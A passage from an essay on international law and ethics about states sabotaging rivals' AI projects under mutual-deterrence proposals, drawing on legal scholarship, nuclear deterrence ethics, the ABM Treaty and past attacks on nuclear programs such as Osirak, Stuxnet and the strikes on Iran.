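On one theory, a state may count a series of connected cyberattacks as a single armed attack, even if each is too small to be one. O'Meara finds general support for this theory among scholars and some among states, but says the law doesn't clearly establish it. If the theory is right, a saboteur who disabled a project's hardware every few months could eventually give the builder a right to use force. The builder would still have to identify the saboteur, and a mistake would mean attacking an innocent country.

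### Covert tampering and the ban on intervention

Corn and Jensen are more permissive about sabotage that causes no physical damage. They think the United States could probably corrupt Chinese training data without this counting as a use of force, and in some circumstances without breaking international law, though they don't advocate it. They compare sabotage with espionage and say no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. Its legality therefore depends on other rules, above all the ban on intervention.

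An intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over a matter that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to develop superintelligence seems to be such a matter as long as no treaty restricts it. If superintelligence could cause human extinction, one country's decision to develop it would endanger every other country. That is a good reason to change the law, but states have not yet agreed to do so.

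Coercion is harder to judge. Corn and Jensen argue that it depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. Corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that international law protects. MAIM would probably count as coercive under this test, because its purpose is to make a rival give up its bid for superintelligence.

A saboteur who covertly spoils a training run and demands nothing has a better legal case. The builder's government can still choose its policy freely, even if the sabotage makes that policy less successful. For this reason, Kurosaki (2026) argues in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that Britain's principle of non-intervention doesn't cover the covert manipulation of training data. So tampering that would otherwise be lawful may become unlawful if the saboteur tells the builder what it must do to make it stop. This is a problem for MAIM,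 in which sabotage is supposed to serve as a warning.

Sabotage might sometimes count as coercion even if the saboteur makes no demand. If the tampering made the whole project impossible, the builder could argue that the saboteur had taken away its choice.

### Sovereignty and espionage

Tampering that isn't coercive may still violate the other state's sovereignty. Kurosaki describes a basic disagreement about what sovereignty means in cyberspace. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorized access to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. For the Tallinn Manual and most Western states, a violation requires physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with government work. Britain does not accept that a separate rule on sovereignty yet exists in cyberspace, and the United States has carefully avoided taking a clear position.

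Applied to AI projects, these views give roughly the following results.

| Act | France and the African Union | Tallinn Manual | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model's weights | Unlawful | Usually no violation | Usually no violation |
| Secretly corrupting training data | Unlawful | Disputed, at least until harm appears | Usually no violation |
| Disabling a data center's computers | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if coercive |

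Corn and Jensen's conclusion about carefully designed sabotage is plausible on the British view, doubtful under the Tallinn Manual, and wrong if France and the African Union are right.

The law is also unsettled on ordinary espionage, the step on the ladder that states use most often and disagree about most. The traditional view is that international law does not prohibit spying itself, but Kurosaki thinks this view is eroding, partly because Austria announced in 2024 that industrial cyber espionage can violate sovereignty. Lubin cites scholars who believe that most peacetime espionage is already unlawful. Leaving malware behind for later use raises the same dispute, because the malware may do no damage for years.

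Kurosaki expects customary law to move toward the French and African position. Customary law consists of rules that states consistently follow because they believe the law requires them to. A majority vote can't create it, and the practice of the states most affected matters a great deal, so the major cyber powers have some ability to slow the change.

The United States has benefited from loose rules because they left its own hackers free to operate, but it now has the world's most valuable AI laboratories to protect. Washington has treated model weights as a matter of national security, yet its legal position gives it no clear basis for calling their theft unlawful under international law. An American government that relied on Corn and Jensen's argument to justify tampering with Chinese training data would have trouble objecting if China did the same to Anthropic. Kurosaki thinks Washington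 can no longer postpone choosing a rule, but does not urge it to adopt the strictest one.

Governments don't weaken the rule against sabotage by breaking it and denying it, however often they do so. As Kurosaki recalls from the Nicaragua case, a rule weakens when states claim a right to break it.

### Countermeasures and necessity

A state whose sabotage breaks one of these rules might still be excused if the sabotage is a countermeasure. When one state wrongs another, the injured state may breach its own obligations to the wrongdoer to make it comply with the law. Countermeasures can't involve force, and they must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible. Briefly cutting off a data center's network might qualify, but secretly corrupting a model would be harder to undo.

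The main difficulty is that the builder usually hasn't wronged anyone. Corn and Jensen find that in most cases AI research isn't a prohibited intervention against another country, so it doesn't justify countermeasures. That would change if the builder had broken a treaty limiting AI. A government also has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights, so it might be responsible if it knew that an AI in one of its data centers was attacking other countries and did nothing to stop it.

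*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the precautionary principle already obliges states to act on potentially severe risks to human health, even without conclusive evidence of how probable they are. If this is correct, a government that allowed reckless recursive self-improvement might be breaking the law, and its potential victims could consider countermeasures. But the article uses the principle to support regulation and human rights cases, which are much milder measures than sabotage. It also derives a duty to cooperate with other states against the threat, so a government that relied on it should presumably try cooperation before sabotage.

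Under the plea of necessity, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that doing so doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. The AI's builder need not have done anything wrong. Kurosaki calls the plea narrow and contested, but it fits the fear of losing control of an AI better than self-defense does, because the peril can be an accident.

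Suppose again that a laboratory's managers are ignoring signs that their AI evades control. The recursion begins tomorrow, and the host government has refused to intervene. If a foreign government cuts the laboratory's power for three days without hurting anyone and then publishes its evidence, its best legal argument is probably necessity.

A state that pleads necessity might still lose. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent, but only if it was certain to occur. A forecast that leading experts dispute would probably not meet that standard. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to create the peril, which would be a problem for any government whose own laboratories were racing toward a recursion. And while necessity might excuse a harmless power cut, it can't excuse an act of aggression such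 as a missile strike, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may not depart.

### Why the threat itself matters

Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as force itself. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal for any reason, threatening it is illegal too. No state that took part in the case suggested otherwise, including those that defended nuclear deterrence. The Court's advisory opinion is not binding but carries great authority.

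Nuclear deterrence can in principle satisfy this rule, because a state may say that it will defend itself against an armed attack. But MAIM's harshest threats are to use force in response to research, which would almost never be self-defense. The International Court of Justice said that a state may not threaten force to make another follow or avoid "certain political or economic paths". Threatening to destroy a rival's data centers with missiles unless it abandons superintelligence seems to be a clear example, as does using the same threat to demand inspections.

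The Court did not decide whether using nuclear weapons might be lawful in an extreme case of self-defense, when a state's survival was at stake. MAIM's defenders could cite this to justify desperate measures, but only by a state that already has a right of self-defense. A rival's project would still have to amount to an armed attack, or at least an imminent one.

A government could lawfully threaten milder measures, such as export controls, or defending itself if a rival used AI to attack it. A threat to corrupt a training run isn't a threat of force, though its purpose might make it an unlawful intervention. Hendrycks and Schmidt's warning that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation" is hard to classify because it doesn't specify the retaliation. Lubin considers the law on threats underdeveloped, so governments will probably have considerable freedom to be vague.

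States also have some freedom to prepare. The Court did not accept that possessing nuclear weapons is in itself an unlawful threat, and the same should be true of developing cyberweapons. A government therefore takes less legal risk by quietly planning a missile strike than by telling its rival which project would provoke one. MAIM's supporters want governments to discuss their red lines openly, because this makes a misunderstanding less likely. The law might make a crisis more dangerous by discouraging such discussion, but relaxing it would allow every powerful state to issue ultimatums about its neighbors' technology.

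The draft treaty that MIRI's researchers propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same problem. Its Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, but states can't enlarge their rights under the Charter by writing another treaty, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority when the two conflict.

To justify attacking one of its own members, the coalition would do better to rely on consent, because members have agreed to these attacks in advance. Even this argument is uncertain, because a government may not be able to give binding consent to an unspecified attack years beforehand, especially if it objects at the time of the attack.

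The coalition could lawfully threaten outsiders only if it had a genuine right of self-defense. If it had none, the openness that Scher and colleagues favor would only make the threat easier to identify as unlawful.

If nearly every country joined, the treaty would be strong evidence that states now interpreted Article 51 more broadly. They might regret that, since a right to attack a dangerous capability before anyone used it would be hard to confine to AI.

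Going to the Security Council, which Article XII treats as an optional first step, could give the coalition a clearer legal basis for force. If the United States and China agreed enough to lead such a treaty, they could ask the other permanent members to support a resolution authorizing force against prohibited projects. The coalition could then openly threaten whatever force the resolution allowed.

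## Whether mutual vulnerability makes mutual sabotage legitimate

The Security Council may never pass such a resolution, and MAIM doesn't require one. MAIM's supporters start from the belief that the great powers can already disable one another's AI projects. Being able to do this doesn't give them the right to, just as two neighbors who could burn down each other's houses have no right to do so. Anyone who thinks the threats are fair because each side threatens only what the other could do to it still has to explain how mutual vulnerability makes sabotage legitimate.

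There are at least four ways to argue that mutual vulnerability makes mutual sabotage morally legitimate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threatening sabotage protects states from domination and leads to better outcomes than an open race, though they don't set out their premises in the form used below. The arguments from reciprocity and tacit consent are reconstructions of how someone might defend MAIM.

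### Reciprocity

1. Each power threatens to sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence.
2. Each accepts the same threat from the other.
3. A state may impose a risk on another if it accepts the same risk in return.
4. Each power may therefore threaten the other and, if the threat fails, carry it out.

A state can be exposed to sabotage without accepting it. One test is whether the US government would say publicly that China may disable an American data center that begins recursive self-improvement. It is easier to find Americans who want to threaten Chinese data centers this way than Americans who would accept the same threat to their own. The MAIM proposal to leave data centers unhardened does give some support to the idea that states accept their vulnerability, since a government that deliberately left its data centers exposed would be accepting a real risk.

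Even if both governments sincerely accepted the risk of being sabotaged, that would show only that neither was a hypocrite. Two feuding families who shoot at each other from their windows may both accept the danger, but that doesn't make the shooting right, and their children never accepted it. Kenny (2021), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, sees little moral difference between the first and second attacker in a nuclear war, "since two wrongs do not make a right".

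The risks may also be very unequal. A state with little AI of its own would lose almost nothing if all states sabotaged one another's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country with a weak AI program that might prefer war if it could no longer disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models. If the right to sabotage depended on reciprocity, Russia would have the weakest claim to it, although it may have one of the strongest reasons to fear domination. Russia's exposure to nuclear retaliation would not strengthen its claim, because nuclear powers have lived with that risk for decades without gaining a right to sabotage one another's factories.

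### Tacit consent

1. Each power knows that its rivals can disable a bid for superintelligence and probably will.
2. It keeps developing frontier AI anyway, without objecting.
3. Continuing without objecting amounts to consent.
4. Sabotage doesn't wrong a state that has consented to it.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat mutual vulnerability as a default that needs only collective recognition, not a treaty. Hendrycks and Schmidt similarly wrote in TIME that MAIM would take hold "as nations wake up to this possibility". This view might suggest an argument from consent, though Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that states have consented.

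A state can know about a danger without consenting to it. Someone who walks home along a street known for robberies doesn't consent to being robbed. Consent also requires an acceptable way to refuse, and under MAIM a state has only bad ones. It could protect its data centers, but its rivals would then suspect a bid for dominance and might attack sooner. It could give up frontier AI, but then it would be at the mercy of any state that continued.

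Hendrycks and Khoja say openly that reluctant states "may still be pressured through deterrence" into arrangements that benefit everyone. A country may have good reason to keep an agreement it made under pressure, such as a peace treaty it signed only because it was losing. But the reason is usually that the terms are tolerable and the alternative is more killing, and the fact that it signed adds little. Likewise, if MAIM is legitimate, it must be because its terms are fair or its results are good.

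### Protection against domination

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. States may use proportionate means to stop anyone from gaining that power over them.
3. The threat of sabotage is proportionate, and nothing milder would work.
4. Sabotage preserves a balance of power and doesn't make the saboteur dominant instead.
5. States may therefore threaten to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence.

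The idea that mutual vulnerability makes mutual sabotage legitimate is central to Hendrycks and Khoja's moral case, alongside their claim that such sabotage is self-defense. Mutual vulnerability does matter, because if every power stays exposed to sabotage, none can disable its rivals' projects and then safely complete its own.

The balance may not survive a successful attack, though. Suppose the United States and China are each a year from superintelligence, and American sabotage sets China back by 18 months. If the United States carries on, it will have superintelligence 18 months before China, gaining the monopoly that the sabotage was supposed to prevent. To be consistent, the United States would have to hold back its own project too. MAIM is meant to apply to any state's bid for dominance, so its supporters should accept this. But the main restraint on the saboteur would be its weakened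 victim's ability to sabotage it in return.

The project might also be beneficial. Suppose a laboratory automates its research to develop vaccines and plans to share them with everyone. From outside, this could look just like a bid for dominance, and AI Frontiers has warned that poor monitoring could lead to unnecessary sabotage of normal activity. If the vaccines would have saved 100,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 deaths, even if the saboteur never hurts anyone directly. The sabotage could still be proportionate if the alternative really was subjugation, but the saboteur has to count those deaths when judging whether it is.

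### Better results than an open race

1. Without MAIM, the powers would race to superintelligence in secret and behind heavy defenses.
2. Such a race would probably end worse than MAIM would, even counting the harm done by sabotage.
3. No better alternative is available.
4. An arrangement is legitimate if it has better results than any available alternative.

Others support at least part of this. Barnett and Scher think a regime of threatened sabotage would probably be safer than an international arms race, although countries could still cause a catastrophe by building misaligned AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, so being safer than an open race is a very low standard.

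The claim that nothing better is available is much more doubtful. Suppose an open race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and MAIM would cut that to 15% but add a 5% chance of an equally terrible war over sabotage, for a total of about 19%. MAIM is then better than the race, but if a mutual promise of restraint, backed by good defenses, would bring the risk down to 15%, the two governments should choose that instead. Being safer than an open race therefore isn't enough to show that MAIM is the best option. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right to doubt voluntary limits, but Mazarr's plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doesn't rely on promises alone.

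Good results also don't fully support the argument's conclusion. A stranger who breaks into your house to fix a gas leak may be justified, but he doesn't gain a right to break in whenever he thinks he smells gas. MAIM is a standing arrangement in which states keep judging and threatening one another. Even if it prevents a disaster, its defenders still have to explain why these governments should have that power.

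### Threats that states mean to carry out

People have lived under mutual vulnerability before, and some moral thinkers accepted it very reluctantly. Hendrickson recalls in *In Defense of Realism* that the philosopher Michael Walzer defended nuclear deterrence in *Just and Unjust Wars*, although it relied on a threat to kill millions of civilians. Walzer wrote, "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it," and judged the threat defensible because a nuclear war would be so much worse.

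Walzer still considered the threat immoral. He thought a state facing a nuclear-armed enemy had no other adequate defense, but must look for an alternative and even take risks to find one. He also thought people tolerated deterrence because it was bloodless. The civilians on each side were hostages, but they could lead normal lives. He doubted anyone would accept deterrence for long if governments had to kill people periodically to keep their threats believable.

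Under MAIM, states are supposed to carry out the milder threats. A government spoils a few training runs partly to show that it might do something worse, so it can't say that it threatens sabotage in order to avoid committing it. But spoiling a training run is far less serious than mass murder and doesn't need that excuse. People can judge it much as they would other deliberate damage. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed state is different because it would kill people and might start a nuclear war. Walzer's defense depends on the hope that nobody will ever carry out the threat, so it doesn't cover a plan to launch such a strike.

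Sabotaging a project before it is finished is in one respect easier to defend than nuclear retaliation. Kenny argues that a country already devastated by a nuclear attack would gain nothing by retaliating, even from a selfish point of view. Its missiles would kill millions without saving anyone. Sabotage might prevent the harm that the saboteur fears, but only if the saboteur has forecast that harm correctly, whereas a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack knows that it happened.

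The US National Conference of Catholic Bishops, in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The bishops accepted it only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, and only as a step toward disarmament. They wanted enough weapons to deter an attack and rejected the pursuit of superiority. They saw no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be right, and considered offensive war of any kind unjustifiable.

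Some of this reasoning supports MAIM. The bishops thought that a balance of forces could protect the independence of nations, including small ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja also present deterrence as a step toward something better. But bombing a data center before its owner had attacked anyone would be offensive war on most readings. The bishops also opposed certain missiles that seemed useful mainly for striking first, because such weapons make the other side afraid. Malware hidden in a rival's data center faces a similar objection, because the rival may find and remove it if the saboteur waits. MAIM's supporters would reply that exposing AI projects is safer than exposing nuclear missiles, which is true as long as nobody believes that losing an AI project means losing everything.

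The bishops' conditions also proved easy to ignore. Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order* recounts their earlier statement that the Church would almost certainly have to condemn even the possession of nuclear weapons if hope for negotiations disappeared. Decades later, the Jesuit magazine America observed that the nuclear powers had made deterrence permanent instead of moving toward disarmament. Some Catholics, such as Tollefsen (2022) in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, hold that even threatening to use nuclear weapons was never permissible.

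Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, takes a middle position. He would keep deterrence for now but stop threatening civilians, and he thinks a government must also work in good faith toward disarmament, because deterrence always leaves something to chance. He compares relying on it to walking across thin ice, since getting this far doesn't prove that the ice will hold. Applied to AI, his view would rule out threats that work by endangering civilians, such as a threat to black out a city to frighten the owner of one data center. It would also require governments to make a real effort to replace sabotage with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this change will come within some years, but set no deadline after which sabotage would stop being acceptable.

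### What the two powers owe everyone else

Suppose the United States and China can each disable the other's AI projects. Brazil can't disable either country's projects and has no frontier project of its own. Its hospitals and banks use American and Chinese cloud services, so an attack on a data center in Virginia could shut down a clinic in Recife. An AI that escaped from a laboratory in either country could also reach Brazil.

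Suppose each project has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that reaches Brazil, and the sabotage has a 3% chance of starting a war that also reaches Brazil. Brazil then faces a total risk of about 7% and can't do anything about the causes. The two powers are in similar danger, but each can halt its own project or call off its sabotage, and each hopes for an enormous reward if its project succeeds.

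Reciprocity doesn't justify mutual sabotage to Brazil, because Brazil imposes no comparable risk on anyone. Nor has Brazil consented, since it cannot avoid the danger. The argument from domination has some merit, because Brazilians might well prefer two rival superpowers to one that controls everything. But those two would also decide which AI projects the rest of the world may have, so to Brazil a balance between them could look a lot like domination by both.

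The best argument for MAIM is that it might still make Brazil safer. If each project carried a 5% risk in an open race, Brazil would face a total risk of nearly 10%, so the 7% risk under MAIM would be an improvement. A Brazilian government might reasonably support MAIM for that reason. But Brazil faces these two options because of what the two powers chose to build, so it can still ask both to slow down, even if MAIM makes it safer than an open race would.

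Winston Churchill made a similar claim to be acting for others' benefit in 1939 and 1940, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to stop iron ore from reaching Germany. He argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, so their rights shouldn't stand in its way. Walzer agreed that the cause was just and that Britain could urge Norway to make sacrifices for it, but he denied that Britain could make that choice for Norway. He thought a country might override a neutral's rights in an extreme emergency, but that the mining in April 1940 was merely expedient.

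Walzer adds that a neutral country keeps its rights even when someone overrides them. If the United States had to disable a Chinese data center to prevent a catastrophe, it would still owe something to the Brazilian patients who lost their medical records. At a minimum, it should pay for the damage and explain why the attack was necessary. Both powers should also keep their sabotage off Brazilian territory unless Brazil agrees. They should hear Brazil's views before they settle on red lines, because these determine much of the danger Brazil faces.

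Brazil has little power to demand any of this. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes how countries like Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could gradually lose control over their policies as they come to depend on foreign AI systems. The London think tank Chatham House advises many middle powers that their most coherent path to AI of their own is to align with the United States or China. Even if that advice is sensible, a country that chooses a side because it has no better option hasn't endorsed that side's sabotage, though it might find it harder to complain.

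Forethought, a research organization, suggests that middle powers first demand a slowdown but, since the United States may not agree, also insist that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to crush them. This would help protect them from domination if outsiders could verify the design. It would not reduce the risk of a war over sabotage, and it couldn't be relied on if the AI stopped following its design.

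### What the ABM Treaty settled

Hendrycks and colleagues draw an analogy with 1972, when the two superpowers formalized their mutual vulnerability in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each side from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), each country could defend two areas at least 1,300 kilometers apart, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they reduced this to one area each.

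The two governments negotiated these limits, published them and registered the treaty with the United Nations. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide anything from them. A joint commission dealt with ambiguous cases, and the parties reviewed the treaty every five years. Either could withdraw by giving six months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

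Americans also had a chance to object. According to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty after weeks of interviews and discussion, and the full Senate then approved it 88 to 2. The treaty allowed a missile defense around Washington, but Congress and the public opposed building one, and the administration quietly dropped the idea. Soviet citizens had no comparable say, so publishing the treaty didn't make it democratic on both sides.

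In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles. The treaty is much better evidence of consent to vulnerability than a state's failure to protect its data centers. But neither country gave the other permission to attack. An AI treaty on the same model might limit how heavily countries could fortify their largest data centers. If China signed it, China would have agreed to remain vulnerable, but the United States would still need a separate justification for sabotaging a Chinese laboratory.

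The treaty's openness would also be hard to copy in practice. A missile remains dangerous after the enemy has counted it, but a cyberattack often depends on a flaw that the victim will fix as soon as it finds out. Rivals could publish the limits they intend to enforce, but probably not how they would enforce them. Each would then have to guess how vulnerable it was, which neither side had to do with missiles in 1972.

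The ABM Treaty offers less guidance about countries outside the agreement. Those countries had no vote on it, and it barred the superpowers from giving them the missile defenses it restricted. It also lasted only as long as both sides wanted it. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Russia therefore had six months' warning, but a government that has merely recognized a standoff can change its mind without telling anyone.

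### From a standoff to a legitimate arrangement

The ABM Treaty suggests that mutual vulnerability could have a better claim to legitimacy if the participants had published rules that applied equally to all of them and a way to check compliance that didn't depend on spying and sabotage. Countries outside the arrangement would also need a say, which the treaty never gave them. MAIM's supporters propose some of these measures.

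| Condition | ABM Treaty | MAIM's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Published text | Talks about red lines and the escalation ladder, with some deliberate ambiguity |
| Equal rules | The same limits for both countries | Sabotage of any state's bid for dominance, but each state judges for itself |
| Voice for outsiders | None | Multilateral talks, with no stated role for states that lack AI or the means of sabotage |
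| Verification | Satellites and a joint commission | Inspections, chip location checks and a joint off-switch |

Verification is the most developed part of the proposal, and it would do the most to reduce mistaken attacks. But MAIM could exist without inspections. A government could then defend sabotage for years by citing the promise of verification, without ever setting up inspections. To prevent this, the powers could agree at the start that their threats would expire on a fixed date unless inspections had begun.

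Each government could improve publicity more quickly by publishing the kinds of AI work it considers intolerable, the steps it would take first and the harm to civilians it would never cause. This would leave less room for the ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja find useful. It would also let citizens and foreign governments object before anyone acted.

Equal rules require each government to name work that it would itself stop doing, and to accept that if it did that work anyway, its rivals could respond with the same measures it threatens against them. Most governments would be reluctant to announce these commitments. But without them, reciprocity only describes what each side is able to do, and a state that wants to dominate could use the argument from domination as cover.

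The largest gap is that outsiders have no voice. Hendrycks and colleagues favor negotiating a share of AI's benefits, which would give other countries something in return for the danger but no say in the risks. Buchanan and Keohane would have an attacker set aside money for compensation, but Hendrycks and Khoja suggest nothing similar. The two powers could invite other countries to the talks about red lines, let them see inspection results and create a fund to compensate them for damage to their services. The powers would then have to hear Brazil's objections before exposing it to their sabotage, though Brazil would not have a veto.

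## What attacks on nuclear programs achieved and how states judged them

No government has admitted attacking a rival's frontier AI project. The closest evidence comes from nuclear programs, which states have bombed, sabotaged and hacked since the Second World War. An attack may badly damage a program and still turn other governments against the attacker, or achieve little and meet almost no protest, so each case needs separate judgments about what the attack did to the program and how other states reacted.

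### What the comparative studies found

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some Iraqi nuclear sites escaped in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States didn't know they existed.

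The most successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb. As Kreps and Fuhrmann point out, this is also when an attack is hardest to justify legally and most likely to bring condemnation. An attack on an AI project would probably involve the same trade-off.

Sixteen cases is a small sample, and it is biased because governments prefer to attack targets they expect to destroy. When Israel bombed Iraq and Syria, each had one main facility, so a single raid could set back the whole program. Governments have often considered attacking harder targets and then held back. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration's options against China included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India dropped the plan at the last minute. The record therefore probably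 makes attacks look more effective than they would be against a large, well-defended program.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It found no sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack if they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, or if they had a history of violent conflict with it. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same estimate for the effect of violent conflict, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't show that the result would hold under different assumptions.

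Some individual decisions don't fit the statistical finding. Indian officials held back from an attack in the 1980s partly because they expected condemnation. In 2007, George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Condemnation seems to restrain some governments, but it probably wouldn't restrain one that believes its survival is at stake. Supporters of MAIM expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as that kind of threat.

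### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and that was subject to international inspection. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have produced several nuclear bombs and Israel would have been lost.

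Twelve days later, the UN Security Council condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council's voting record shows that all 15 members, including the United States, voted in favor. According to Palquest, an online encyclopedia on Palestine, the Council also told Israel to refrain from such attacks or threats and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But it imposed no sanctions.

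The raid's effect on Iraq's program is more disputed. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons program. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

Before the raid, Iraqi political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of the finding in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. After it, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site, and by 1987 Iraq had begun work on weaponization, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The institute cites political scientist Scott Silverstone, who uses the raid as an example of a "preventive war paradox",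 in which a military success makes the attacker less safe in the long run.

Nobody can know what Saddam would have done if Israel hadn't destroyed the Osirak reactor. He was already at war with Iran, which gave him other reasons to want a bomb. Israel's defenders can also argue that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower route, which left it without a bomb when the 1991 war began. But the Iraqi program ended because of that war and the inspections that followed. If Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, Iraq might have built a bomb, and people might now see the raid as the reason.

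### Stuxnet, 2009–2010

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for cyber sabotage of an AI project. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) judged in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that the worm could have been responsible. They were cautious because this type of centrifuge often broke anyway, though not usually in such numbers. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so most survived.

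The Institute for Science and International Security (2010), a Washington think tank, quoted Iran's president admitting to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

It is less clear how much time the attack gained. In a later report quoted by the Iran Times, the institute said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months, probably to limit further damage. But it continued to accumulate low-enriched uranium from the centrifuges that still worked.

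Stuxnet drew little diplomatic backlash. No government claimed the attack, and as Corn and Jensen noted, no state has called it a use of force. Secrecy also added to the damage, because the Iranians probably didn't know at first why their centrifuges were breaking. The attack may have delayed Iran's program, but it didn't prevent the program from growing, and Iran had far more centrifuges by 2025 than it had before Stuxnet.

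### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. According to Fuhrmann, Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about the site, and few leaders condemned Israel.

This is the clearest success among the peacetime attacks. Syria relied on foreign help and didn't rebuild its single reactor. Some also credit the raid with keeping a working reactor from the Islamic State, which took control of the area in 2014. The National Interest's *Did the Israeli Air Force Stop Syria From Getting Nuclear Weapons?* is more cautious. It notes that the Syrian government would probably have defended an active reactor more vigorously, and that the Islamic State couldn't have made a usable weapon from it.

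Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike* reported that Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, thought the silence amounted to tacit approval. He may be partly right, but governments that disliked the raid could also say nothing without seeming to endorse it. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge the raid until March 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*. Syria also had reason to avoid attention, since a full debate would have raised the question of what it had been building.

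### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. The damage was much greater than in any earlier case. In September 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the affected plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

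Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In June 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said that his agency hadn't been able to verify this material for a year (IAEA, 2026). Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (August 2026) said the uranium might be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

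The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire followed on April 7, but fighting resumed that summer. In the second campaign, they hit a heavy water plant, a uranium processing plant and, for the second time, a centrifuge factory at Karaj, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026). The IAEA's first reports after these attacks, in June, showed very little change from February, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. Inspectors had almost no access and therefore little new to report, so the reports don't show that the attacks did nothing.

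#### What the inspectors lost

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and they never went. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

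The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian sites that the attacks hadn't affected, but not to those that Israel and the United States had bombed. Inspections stopped in February 2026. When the agency's board met that November, its only inspections in Iran during the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

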